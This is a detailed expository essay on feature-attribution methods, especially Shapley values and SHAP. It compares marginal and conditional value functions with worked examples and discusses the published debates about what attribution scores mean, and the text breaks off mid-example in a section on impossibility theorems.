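# What feature-attribution scores tell us: claims about the world, claims about a model, or descriptions

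## What a feature-attribution score is, and three ways to read it

Feature-attribution methods explain a predictive model by giving each input variable a number, the attribution score, for its share in a prediction. A bank might use the scores to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, and a cancer biologist might use them to choose genes for further tests. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave them their usual name in machine learning, SHAP (for "Shapley additive explanations").

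Feature-attribution scores are now routine to compute, but it is harder to agree on what they mean. Some people read a score as a fact about the model. Others read it as a fact about the patients or borrowers the data came from. A third group reads it as a summary of a function, which supports no further conclusion without an argument. These readings are easy to confuse because the same short sentence, such as "age matters", fits all of them.

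### The fitted model and the function behind the data

A predictive model is a function that takes values for a set of features (input variables such as age, income or the expression of a gene) and returns a number, for instance a predicted exam grade or the predicted log odds that a borrower will default. A training algorithm searches a class of functions for one that predicts recorded outcomes well. The function it finds is the fitted model, written $f$. Training on another sample of data, or with another algorithm, would usually have produced a different $f$.

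Training is meant to approximate a target function that nobody can access directly. The target depends on the loss. When the algorithm minimises squared error, the target is the population regression function, $E[Y \mid X = x]$, which is the true average outcome $Y$ among everyone whose features have the values $x$. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) explains that the target is the median outcome when a model is trained on absolute error.

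Their running example is the mathematics grades of pupils in Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model with one feature, the pupil's grade in Portuguese, predicts 10.46 for a pupil with an average Portuguese grade and adds 0.77 for each further point. A neural network that uses all the recorded features reduces the mean squared error on held-out pupils from 16.0 to 8.9. Both are fitted models of the same grades, and neither is the population regression function. The increase of exactly 0.77 per point describes the linear model's predictions but need not describe the network's predictions or the pupils' actual grades.

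### Scores for one case and scores for many

A local score applies to a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee describe SHAP values as explaining how to get from the model's average prediction to its prediction for a particular case, with each feature raising or lowering the prediction. A global score covers a whole population or dataset. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) write in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the two most common ways to compute one are averaging the absolute values of the local scores and averaging their squares.

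Averaging absolute or squared local scores discards their signs, so a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half can rank highest. It also makes rare, large contributions hard to see. Suppose one feature has a local score of 5 for one person in a hundred and 0 for the rest, while another has a score of 0.05 for everybody. Both have a mean absolute score of 0.05, but their mean squared scores are 0.25 and 0.0025, so they tie on one of the two usual summaries and not on the other. This matters in medicine, where a risk factor can have a large effect on few people. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, modelled the risk of death over twenty years for 14,407 people using 79 features, and identified such risk factors by keeping the local scores and examining them together.

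### The Shapley formula

Shapley's calculation starts from a value function $v$: a rule that gives every set $S$ of features a number for what the set is worth when the other features are absent. With $d$ features in all, collected in the set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the amount that feature $i$ adds when it joins the set $S$. If the features join one at a time in a random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have joined before $i$. The score is therefore the average amount that $i$ adds when it joins, over all possible orders. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/3 when $S$ contains both of the other features, and 1/6 when $S$ contains only one of them.

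(The number of sets doubles with every feature. At twenty features there are over a million, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit of exact calculation at about that point for models in general. Software samples the orders, or exploits the structure of particular models such as decision trees.)

Sarpong and Commey give a small example. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the case is $(1, 1)$, and an absent feature takes the value 0. The empty set and each feature alone have value 0, and the pair has value 1. Whichever feature is added second contributes the whole 1. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2.

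What recommends this way of dividing, over the many others one could invent, is a theorem. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms for every value function:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the worth of all the features together minus the worth of none.
- **Symmetry.** If two features add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
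- **Null player.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets a score of 0.
- **Linearity.** If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof of uniqueness starts with a game in which a set is worth 1 if it contains every member of some team $T$ and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ add nothing, so the null player axiom gives them 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them an equal share of the 1. Every value function for which the empty set is worth 0 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes its scores. If the empty set has a nonzero worth, subtracting that worth from every set leaves the scores unchanged, because the formula uses only differences.

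The theorem takes $v$ as given, but a fitted model does not determine $v$. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the analyst has to choose what the model "predicts" when a feature is absent. In the product example, suppose an absent $x_1$ takes the value 1 instead of 0, and nothing else changes. Then $x_2$ alone is worth 1, $x_1$ alone is worth 0, and the scores for the same case and the same model change from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). Neither pair of scores is wrong, because each compares the prediction with a different starting point.

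Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, once the treatment of absent features is settled. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, listed nine earlier approaches built on Shapley's idea or its extensions, found that they lead to very different scores, and concluded that this multiplicity makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little strong, since the theorem is true and useful to anyone who has a reason to choose a particular $v$, but it doesn't justify that choice. More important for what follows, they also point out that the axioms are conditions on $v$, though people tend to read them as conditions on $f$. A null player is a feature that adds nothing to the value $v$ assigns to any set, so a feature that the model never uses may or may not be a null player.

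### An example with two correlated features

In this example, two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Their correlation is 0.8, so someone with a high $X_1$ tends to have a high $X_2$. The fitted model is $f(x) = 2x_1$, which does not use $x_2$. The case to explain is $x = (1, 1)$, where the model predicts 2.

If the empty set is worth the average prediction, which is 0, then three of the four values the formula needs are not in dispute: $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and both $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{1, 2\})$ equal 2, because $x_1$ alone fixes the output. By efficiency, the two scores add up to 2. Since $x_2$ adds $v(\{2\})$ when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives second, its score is the average over the two orders, which is half of $v(\{2\})$, and $x_1$ gets the rest.

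The scores therefore depend on what $x_2$ is worth by itself. One could hold that it is worth nothing, because the model never uses it, or that it is worth something, because a high $x_2$ makes a high $x_1$ more likely, and therefore a high prediction too. Both positions have serious defenders, and both are compatible with the four axioms.

### "x2 matters", read three ways

Suppose someone looks at the score of $x_2$ in this example and reports that $x_2$ matters, or that it does not. What would make the report true?

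It could be a model claim, a statement whose truth depends only on how the fitted model behaves. "$x_2$ matters" is then true if changing $x_2$ alone can change the output of $f$, and false otherwise. It is false for $f(x) = 2x_1$, and anyone who has the function can check this without recorded outcomes. The refused applicant needs an answer of this kind. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the mechanism to explain in that case is the bank's own model, however well or badly it predicts who repays.

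The score could instead be read as a world claim, which is a statement about the process behind the data that is true or false whatever model anyone fitted. Chen and colleagues give the example of searching for genes that determine how a patient's leukaemia responds to a drug. The biologist has no particular interest in the linear model that training happened to produce, since many other models might represent the biology equally well. *FADO* (2026), which proposes a way of estimating causal importance, likewise says that scientific work often studies the data-generating process and not any specific model.

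Even as a world claim, though, "$x_2$ matters" can mean several things. *Null importance* (2026) separates them by giving each sense of relevance a null, an exact statement of what it means for a feature to be irrelevant in that sense. One null for $X_2$ is that the average outcome is the same at every value of $X_2$. Another is that the average outcome is the same at every value of $X_2$ *among cases with the same $X_1$*. A third is that intervening to change $X_2$ would not change the outcome. A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses and relevant in another, so a world claim has a definite meaning only once its null is stated.

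On the descriptive reading, "$x_2$ matters" is not true or false until it is restated as the claim that the score of $x_2$ equals a certain number, under a stated value function and at a stated case. We can then check that claim by arithmetic. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, defend a similar view. They argue that a score is a statistic of a function, and that it can be interpreted only if its link to some intuitive concept is clear. They think this link is unclear for the popular attribution methods.

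### One number, different verdicts

So far the running example leaves the outcome $Y$ unspecified, so two different populations fit it equally well. In population A, $Y = 2X_1$ plus random noise. In population B, $Y = 1.2X_1 + X_2$ plus random noise. Suppose an analyst trained the model on $X_1$ alone. In population A the best prediction is $2x_1$. In population B, cases with $X_1 = x_1$ have an average $X_2$ of $0.8x_1$, so the best prediction is $1.2x_1 + 0.8x_1 = 2x_1$. With enough data the analyst arrives at the same $f$ in both.

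| What "x2 matters" asserts | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Model claim: changing x2 alone can change f | false | false |
| World claim: the average outcome varies with X2 | true | true |
| World claim: it varies with X2 among cases with equal X1 | false | true |
| Descriptive reading: nothing beyond the score itself | no verdict | no verdict |

The Shapley score of $x_2$ depends on the fitted model, the distribution of the features, the case and the value function. All four can be the same in A and B, so the score is the same too, whichever value function we choose. But one of the claims about the world is false in A and true in B, so even a carefully computed score cannot settle that claim.

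The readings lead to different conclusions whatever the score is. If it is 0, it is right to conclude that the model ignores $x_2$ in both populations, but wrong to conclude that $X_2$ adds nothing to $X_1$ in B. The score will be positive if the method credits $x_2$ for its correlation with $x_1$. A refused applicant who changed $x_2$ because of that score would be wasting effort, but a researcher looking for any feature that carries information about $Y$ would be correctly informed.

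### When a description is also evidence

A score that describes a model can also be evidence about the world if further premises connect the two. Here, the missing premise is that the fitted model $f$ equals the population regression function. This is true in population A, so whatever holds of the way $f$ depends on its inputs also holds of the average outcome. In population B, $f$ differs from the population regression function by $X_2 - 0.8X_1$, a gap with a mean square of 0.36. An analyst can look for that gap by refitting the model with $X_2$ included, which lowers the mean squared error on new cases by about 0.36 in population B and leaves it unchanged in population A.

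Freiesleben and colleagues build their account of scientific inference on this connection. A fitted model can answer a question only if the best possible predictor could, perhaps with some added knowledge of how the features are distributed. In that case, a fitted model close to the best predictor gives an approximate answer, and the remaining task is to estimate how far off it may be. They also think that much of the disagreement over attribution methods comes from confusing two jobs. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against a standard, while a scientist wants to learn from a model that there is already some reason to trust. The Portuguese grades show how far a model can be from justifying that trust. The drop in error from 16.0 to 8.9 is good evidence that the one-feature model was far from the population regression function for all the recorded features, but it does not show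 that the network is close to that function.

A more direct approach is to apply the Shapley formula to the population regression function instead of $f$. Whitehouse and colleagues call this the model-agnostic setting. The resulting score is about the population by definition, regardless of which model anyone fitted, but it has to be estimated because the function is unknown. The analyst also still has to choose a value function.

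### Other attribution methods

Methods outside the Shapley family raise the same question of meaning. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs of $f$ near one case and reports its coefficients. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much accuracy falls. Gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients add up the slope of $f$ along a path from a reference input to the case. Permutation importance uses the recorded outcomes, but that alone does not make its score a claim about the world. Shuffling $x_2$ cannot change the predictions of $f(x) = 2x_1$, so the score for $x_2$ is 0 in both population A and population B.

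Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for language models have no fixed meaning until someone specifies, among other things, which pieces of text can receive credit. When he scored single next-word predictions, 29% of the attribution went to words the model had just generated and 25% to the user's question. The scores were correct for those predictions, but anyone who read them as an account of how the prompt led to the answer would have misread them.

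## Two ways of leaving a feature out, and the dispute between them

The example with two correlated features still needs one more number, the worth of $x_2$ when $x_1$ is absent. The two usual ways of finding it both fill in the absent feature with many possible values and average the model's outputs, but they differ in where the values come from.

The marginal value function takes them from the whole population, whatever the known features are:

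$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The known values $x_S$ stay fixed, and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the remaining features of a randomly chosen member of the population. In practice a program copies the case, overwrites the absent features with those of a random record, runs the model on the result, and averages over many records. The conditional value function uses only members of the population who share the known values:

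$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Putting these into the Shapley formula gives marginal and conditional Shapley values, which many papers call interventional and observational.

The word "marginal" can mislead. The absent features all come from the same record, so they keep their correlations with one another and lose only their correlations with the known features. This changes the result in an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, where $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and both features are 0 in half the population and 1 in the other half. The average output is 1/2 if both features come from the same record, but 1/4 if each comes from a separate record.

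### The example solved

The model is $f(x) = 2x_1$, the case is $(1, 1)$, and the correlation between the features is 0.8. The value $v(\{2\})$ is the average output when $x_2$ is held at 1 and $x_1$ is filled in. The marginal version draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where its mean is 0, so the average output is 0. The conditional version draws $x_1$ from people whose $x_2$ is also 1. If the two features are jointly normal, the mean of $x_1$ among those people is the correlation times $x_2$, which is 0.8, so the average output is 1.6.

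The rest is bookkeeping over the two orders in which the features can arrive:

| Order of arrival | Marginal: x1 adds, x2 adds | Conditional: x1 adds, x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 2, 0 | 0.4, 1.6 |
| Average over both orders | **2, 0** | **1.2, 0.8** |

If the correlation is $\rho$ instead of 0.8, the conditional scores are $(2 - \rho, \rho)$. They equal the marginal scores when the features are uncorrelated and divide the prediction equally when $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$.

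Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, but Kernel SHAP, their algorithm for any kind of model, computes marginal scores because it treats features as independent when it fills in absent ones. Anyone who quotes the definition and runs Kernel SHAP therefore reports a different quantity from the one they defined.

### Setting an input and observing a feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this supposed approximation is the right quantity. Their argument starts from a distinction between a feature of a real object and the number given to the model. An applicant's income normally matches the entry in the bank's computer, but a clerk who mistypes the entry changes the prediction without changing the applicant's income.

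1. The thing to explain is the model's output, and in particular why it differs from the average output. The outcome in the world, such as whether the applicant repays, does not come into it.
2. The inputs cause the output. This holds whatever causes what among the real features, because the computer calculates $f$ from its inputs and from nothing else.
3. To measure the influence of a cause, one has to set it. Looking at cases in which $x_2$ happens to be high will not do, because $x_1$ tends to be high in those cases too, and its influence gets mixed in.
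4. Setting some inputs leaves the others alone, so they keep their usual joint distribution.

Together these give the marginal value function. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that someone sets and does not merely observe,

$$E[\text{output} \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The argument is strong because it assumes so little. An analyst usually doesn't know whether income affects education or the reverse, and doesn't have to. (Versions of Shapley values that do model causes among the real features are a separate matter.) The argument depends mainly on its premise about what needs explaining. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) starts from a different premise, that $v(S)$ should resemble the prediction as it looks to someone who knows only the features in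 $S$. The four steps don't show that this is a bad place to start. On this view the conditional average is the natural choice, because it is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. A person who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ should guess that the model's output is 1.6, and guessing 0 would ignore what they know.

Sundararajan and Najmi had reached a similar preference through an axiom. They call a feature a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features, and their Dummy axiom requires every dummy to score 0. Unlike Shapley's null player axiom, Dummy is a condition on $f$. Marginal scores satisfy it because, if $f$ ignores $x_i$, fixing $x_i$ changes none of the averages, so $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$. Conditional scores violate it because fixing $x_i$ changes which people enter the average.

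The violation is easy to produce with ordinary data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a Lasso model (a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero) to the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model kept three of the ten features, but the other seven still received nonzero conditional scores. An auditor using these scores to check whether such a model used a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it did.

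Still, the axiom does not add much to the causal argument. Anyone who wants a claim about the model already accepts it, and anyone who wants to know what $x_2$ reveals about the prediction has a reason to reject it. Their further complaint, that conditional scores are not linear in $f$, depends on changing the list of features. They score $y^2$ with only $y$ on the list, $x$ with only $x$, and the sum with both. If both features stay on the list throughout, the scores add up, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages.

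Both camps also ran experiments, but each took its own version of the score as correct, so the results don't show which version to use. Janzing and colleagues tested the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and sensor readings from smartphones. They took $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, the coefficient times the distance from the mean, as the correct score, and the marginal version came closer. But that expression *is* the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal version had to match it, apart from sampling error. Aas and colleagues simulated three normal features and a linear model, and took the conditional Shapley value as the truth. They found that Kernel SHAP did worse than every alternative they tried once the correlation passed 0.05. They warn that assuming independence can give "very wrong" explanations, meaning that marginal scores are poor estimates of conditional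 ones, which is correct.

### Cases that could not exist

A better objection to marginal scores concerns the inputs on which they depend. Overwriting some features of a real case with those of another can produce a person who is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 20 kilograms. The training data contained nobody like that, so nothing in training controlled the output there. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this the clearest reason to avoid the marginal version. (The data manifold is the region of feature combinations that real cases occupy.)

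The objection is hard to dismiss in its algebraic form. Suppose that $X_2$ always equals $X_1$. Then the functions $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $102x_1 - 100x_2$ give the same output in every case that can occur, so no amount of data from the population can distinguish them. At $(1, 1)$, their marginal scores are $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(102, -100)$ respectively, but their conditional scores are all $(1, 1)$.

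Frye and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this. They trained a neural network on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in the output when the entry for sex was flipped. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. The marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero, but the conditional scores were similar for both networks.

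The zero correctly measures the effect of flipping the entry for sex. But if the two networks give nearly everyone the same prediction, nearly all of any gap between the predictions for men and women must remain after the change. An auditor who cleared the network because of the zero would miss that gap. This is the reverse of the mistake that worried Sundararajan and Najmi. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by deciding beforehand whether the rule forbids using the entry for sex or forbids predictions that differ by sex.

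Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment on simulated data, where the reason for each prediction was known. They generated 10,000 cases, each with 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features pointed to the opposite value from the rest, which made those cases outliers. An isolation forest, an algorithm that scores how unusual a case is, separated the outliers perfectly. A good explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the five deviant features. Marginal scores failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when noise was minimal and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional scores failed far less often. Marginal scores failed because overwriting features mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, which created new outliers.

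Defenders of the marginal version reply by distinguishing features from inputs. A person cannot be 1.9 metres tall and weigh 20 kilograms, but a computer will accept those inputs and return a number, and that number is a fact about $f$. Such facts can matter. If a clerk mistypes $x_2$, the function $102x_1 - 100x_2$ will return something absurd, while $2x_1$ will still return the right answer, so anyone about to use one of these functions should want to know which it is. The reply works for questions about what the function does with any possible input, but most people who ask why a real case got a high outlier score want to know how it differs from other real cases, and the reply doesn't help them.

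### Trouble on both sides

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept the complaints of both camps and conclude that the choice is a "catch-22". They object that the marginal version creates impossible cases. For example, analysts often add a feature calculated from others, such as $X_3 = X_1 X_2$. Overwriting $x_3$ while keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ will then almost always violate that equation.

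The first problem with the conditional version is practical. With $d$ features, it requires the distribution of the absent features given the known ones for each of the $2^d$ sets, and there is rarely enough data for that. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when each of a person's values is unique in the dataset, as easily happens with continuous measurements, only that person matches on any feature, so every feature gets the same score. Smoothing, by averaging over people with similar values, avoids this, but the scores then depend on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

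A deeper problem is that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues prove this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Let $f = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean 0, and consider the case $(1, 1)$. As in the earlier product example, each feature scores 1/2. Now add a third feature $c$, an exact copy of $b$. Feature $a$ adds 1 whenever it comes after $b$ or $c$, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so its score rises to 2/3. Features $b$ and $c$ get 1/6 each. Feature $a$ now scores twice as much as $b$ and $c$ combined, although neither $a$ nor the predictions have changed. Similarly, two auditors who disagree about whether a postcode and the district it encodes are one feature or two will report different scores for income.

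Kumar and colleagues also raise problems that no choice of value function removes. When $f$ is the product of $d$ independent features with mean 0, every feature scores $f(x)/d$, even if one value is enormous and the others are small. A score is also a poor guide to action, even with a single feature, where correlations between features play no role. Suppose $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$ and $X$ is standard normal. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature scores 2. The function peaks at 1, so any change to $x$ lowers the output, but someone who wants a higher output might take the positive score as a reason to raise $x$.

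These points refute the idea that a Shapley value measures a feature's importance in general, but they matter less to someone with a narrow question. For example, the score's dependence on the list of features is a problem if the score is meant to be a property of income, but not if the analyst wanted to divide the prediction among these particular pieces of information. Kumar and colleagues establish that the user has to supply the question, and they doubt, with some evidence from studies of data scientists, that users do.

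### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

Chen and colleagues answered the charge of a catch-22 by arguing that the right choice depends on the analyst's purpose. They recommend marginal scores for an analyst who wants to be "true to the model" and conditional scores for one who wants to be "true to the data". They add that most explanations of AI systems are meant to explain the model, so marginal scores should be the usual choice. They support this with linear models on three real datasets.

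Chen and colleagues first used health survey records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). Its marginal score is zero for everyone, since the model does not take it as an input. When they included BMI in the conditional scores, it received substantial credit, and the other features became relatively less important. When they computed conditional scores for only the four features in the model, the results were close to the marginal ones. They see a use for this in detecting bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even if the developer has excluded it. They concede that a plain correlation analysis could find such proxies too. The scores were computed from the fitted coefficients and the features' means and covariances,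 with no further use of the recorded deaths after training, so they show that BMI is informative about the model's prediction of death.

For the loan experiment, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict the log odds that a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time, tracking the predicted log odds. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. The result is correct, but algebra guarantees that no other ranking could do better than the marginal one. In a model that is linear in the log odds, the marginal score of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature returns to its average $\mu_i$. The experiment is best taken as a demonstration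 of what marginal scores mean for linear models. It also measures only changes in the model's prediction, not whether an applicant who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

The third experiment is the most informative, because its result was not fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues started with real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so the correlations were realistic and the causal genes were known. They fitted a Lasso model, ranked the genes by average absolute score, once using marginal scores and once using conditional scores, and counted how many of the 40 appeared as they went down each list. Both rankings beat a random order, and the conditional ranking found more of the causal genes than the marginal one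 at every position.

This happens because Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and give the rest a coefficient of zero. If it drops the causal gene, that gene gets a marginal score of zero and disappears from the ranking. Its conditional score is still positive, because the causal gene predicts the one that Lasso kept.

Chen and colleagues then kept the marginal scores but replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients and so tends to share weight among correlated genes. This also recovered more causal genes than marginal scores of the Lasso model, and they judged it about as effective as using conditional scores. Estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

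These experiments are from 2020, and the dispute has continued since. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution and trace much of the disagreement between methods to it.

### Two choices inside one slogan

The Elastic Net result fits badly with the slogan. Marginal scores are supposed to be true to the model, yet here they did well at the task that called for being true to the data. The model had changed. An analyst chooses both how to remove features and which function to score, and the slogan conflates these two choices.

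A third population, C, distinguishes them. The features are as before, with a correlation of 0.8, but now $Y = X_1 + X_2$ plus random noise, so the population regression function is $x_1 + x_2$. The fitted model is still $2x_1$. This is a believable mistake, because its mean squared distance from the regression function is 0.4, and the best model that uses $x_1$ alone, $1.8x_1$, only reduces this to 0.36.

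At $(1, 1)$, both versions give each feature of the regression function a score of 1. In the marginal version, each feature alone is worth 1 and the pair is worth 2. In the conditional version, when $x_1 = 1$ the expected value of $x_2$ is 0.8, and vice versa, so each feature alone is worth 1.8. The first feature added therefore contributes 1.8 and the second 0.2, which average to 1.

| Function scored, at the case (1, 1) | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
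|---|---|---|
| Fitted model, 2x1 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Population regression function, x1 + x2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Moving from the left column to the right brings the fitted model's scores closer to $(1, 1)$ but not all the way, and the improvement depends on the population. In population A, where the outcome was $2X_1$ plus noise, the same model and features give the same $(1.2, 0.8)$, so conditional scores cannot be used to distinguish A from C. The slogan describes this as a move from the model to the data, but conditional scores reflect the correlations among the features, which are only part of the data.

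Moving down the table, from the fitted model to the population regression function, is what turns scores into claims about the world. The slogan leaves out the lower left cell, which holds marginal scores that are facts about the population. These scores can also be estimated in practice, since Whitehouse and colleagues have worked out confidence intervals for them.

Elastic Net helped because it moved the fitted model down the table. If we minimise the mean squared error plus 0.5 times the sum of the squared coefficients, the best linear model in population C is $0.78x_1 + 0.78x_2$, which weights the two features equally, as the true function does, but with coefficients that are too small. The same penalty in population A gives $1.07x_1 + 0.50x_2$, although the true function there does not use $x_2$. Sharing credit among correlated features, whether through the penalty or through conditional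 scores, therefore assumes that the features the model dropped mattered. That assumption held for the simulated genes, where Lasso had evidently discarded many that mattered, but it need not hold elsewhere.

There is a sound idea behind "true to the data", and Frye and colleagues state it with the condition it needs. If $f$ equals the population regression function, then the conditional value of a set is the average outcome among people who share its values:

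$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[\,E[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big] = E[Y \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Conditional scores then divide up the information that the features carry about the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data, using people's use of ten other drugs to predict whether they had ever taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest (an average of many decision trees) on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features, and used the accuracy of those forests as the value function. The scores from these forests agreed with the conditional scores of the single forest trained on all ten features. This is good evidence that the single forest was close enough to the best predictor for this purpose. An analyst with few features can run the same check. In population C, where the fitted model is not the regression function, the conditional value of $x_2$ alone is 1.6, while the true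 average outcome is 1.8.

The two versions agree in the bottom row of the table only because of the case chosen. Sarpong and Commey write that the two versions yield different Shapley values unless the features are independent. That is right as a general rule, but at $(1, 1)$ the symmetry of $x_1 + x_2$ hides the difference. At $(1, 0)$ the regression function scores $(1, 0)$ in the marginal version and $(1.4, -0.4)$ in the conditional one. The second conditional score is negative because $x_1 = 1$ leads us to expect an $x_2$ of 0.8, and learning that it is only 0 lowers the expected outcome. The fitted model scores $(2, 0)$ in both versions at that case, so someone who compared them there on the fitted model alone would conclude that the choice between them made no difference.

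## Scores read as claims about a model

Reading scores as claims about the model is attractive mainly because anyone with access to the fitted model $f$ can run it on any input, whereas the population regression function is unknown. No later discovery about who repays loans can change the model's output. Once the analyst has specified the applicant and the records used to fill in absent features, a marginal Shapley value is a definite number, which somebody else can check without assuming anything about the world.

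People use the same score to answer different questions about $f$, so a correct score can still be the wrong answer to a particular question. An auditor may want to know whether the model uses an applicant's age at all. The applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. The loan officer who has to justify the decision wants to know which entries drove it.

### Does the model use the feature?

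By the Dummy axiom, a nonzero marginal score shows that the model uses the feature. A nonzero conditional score does not.

A score of 0 is harder to interpret. Suppose that two features are always equal, both 0 in half the population and both 1 in the other half, and that the model returns these outputs:

| Output of f | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only real cases are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the average output is 0.5. At $(0,0)$, fixing $x_1$ alone gives an average output of 1 (the average of 0 and 2), fixing $x_2$ alone gives 0.5, and fixing both gives 0. Fixing $x_1$ first therefore raises the average by 0.5, and fixing it second lowers it by 0.5, so $x_1$ scores 0. The same cancellation happens at $(1,1)$. An auditor who averaged the absolute marginal scores over the whole population would report 0 for $x_1$, yet changing $x_1$ alone changes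 the output by 1 in every real case.

When the features are independent, a feature that scores 0 in every possible case has no effect on the output (except perhaps at inputs with probability zero). But features in real data are seldom independent, and the auditor can more easily test whether the model uses $x_1$ by changing its entry in a record, leaving the rest alone and running the model again. If the output changes even once, the model uses $x_1$.

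### Would a different value change the output?

People often use scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, one study of cancer trials interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) discusses that study and proves that such inferences are not guaranteed to be correct in general.

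Their theorem covers any attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some background data, which is the efficiency axiom applied to predictions. Linear means that whenever $f$ is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when features are correlated, as the score of 0.8 for the unused $x_2$ in the running example shows. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, but that same score could mislead someone asking what a change in $x_2$ would do.

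The theorem concerns a person who sees only the score and wants to know how $f$ behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The person may use any rule to turn the score into an answer, including a random one. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its success rates on the rising model and the falling model where it does worst. Someone who ignores the score and answers "rising" with probability 0.7 is right with probability 0.7 on every rising model and 0.3 on every falling one. These rates add up to 1, as they do for any other fixed probability. According to the theorem, no rule based on the score can guarantee a total above 1.

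Here, "no better than random guessing" means that we cannot use the score alone to rule out models for which it points the wrong way, not that scores point the wrong way for half of the models people train.

The proof requires the class of models to contain functions that behave as specified near the case and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. It also requires the background data to include some values outside the neighbourhood. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0, meet the first condition once they reach a modest size. One training record far enough from the case meets the second.

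An example with a single feature $t$ shows why this is enough. Let the background be uniform between $-1$ and $1$, let the case be $t = 0$, and compare two models:

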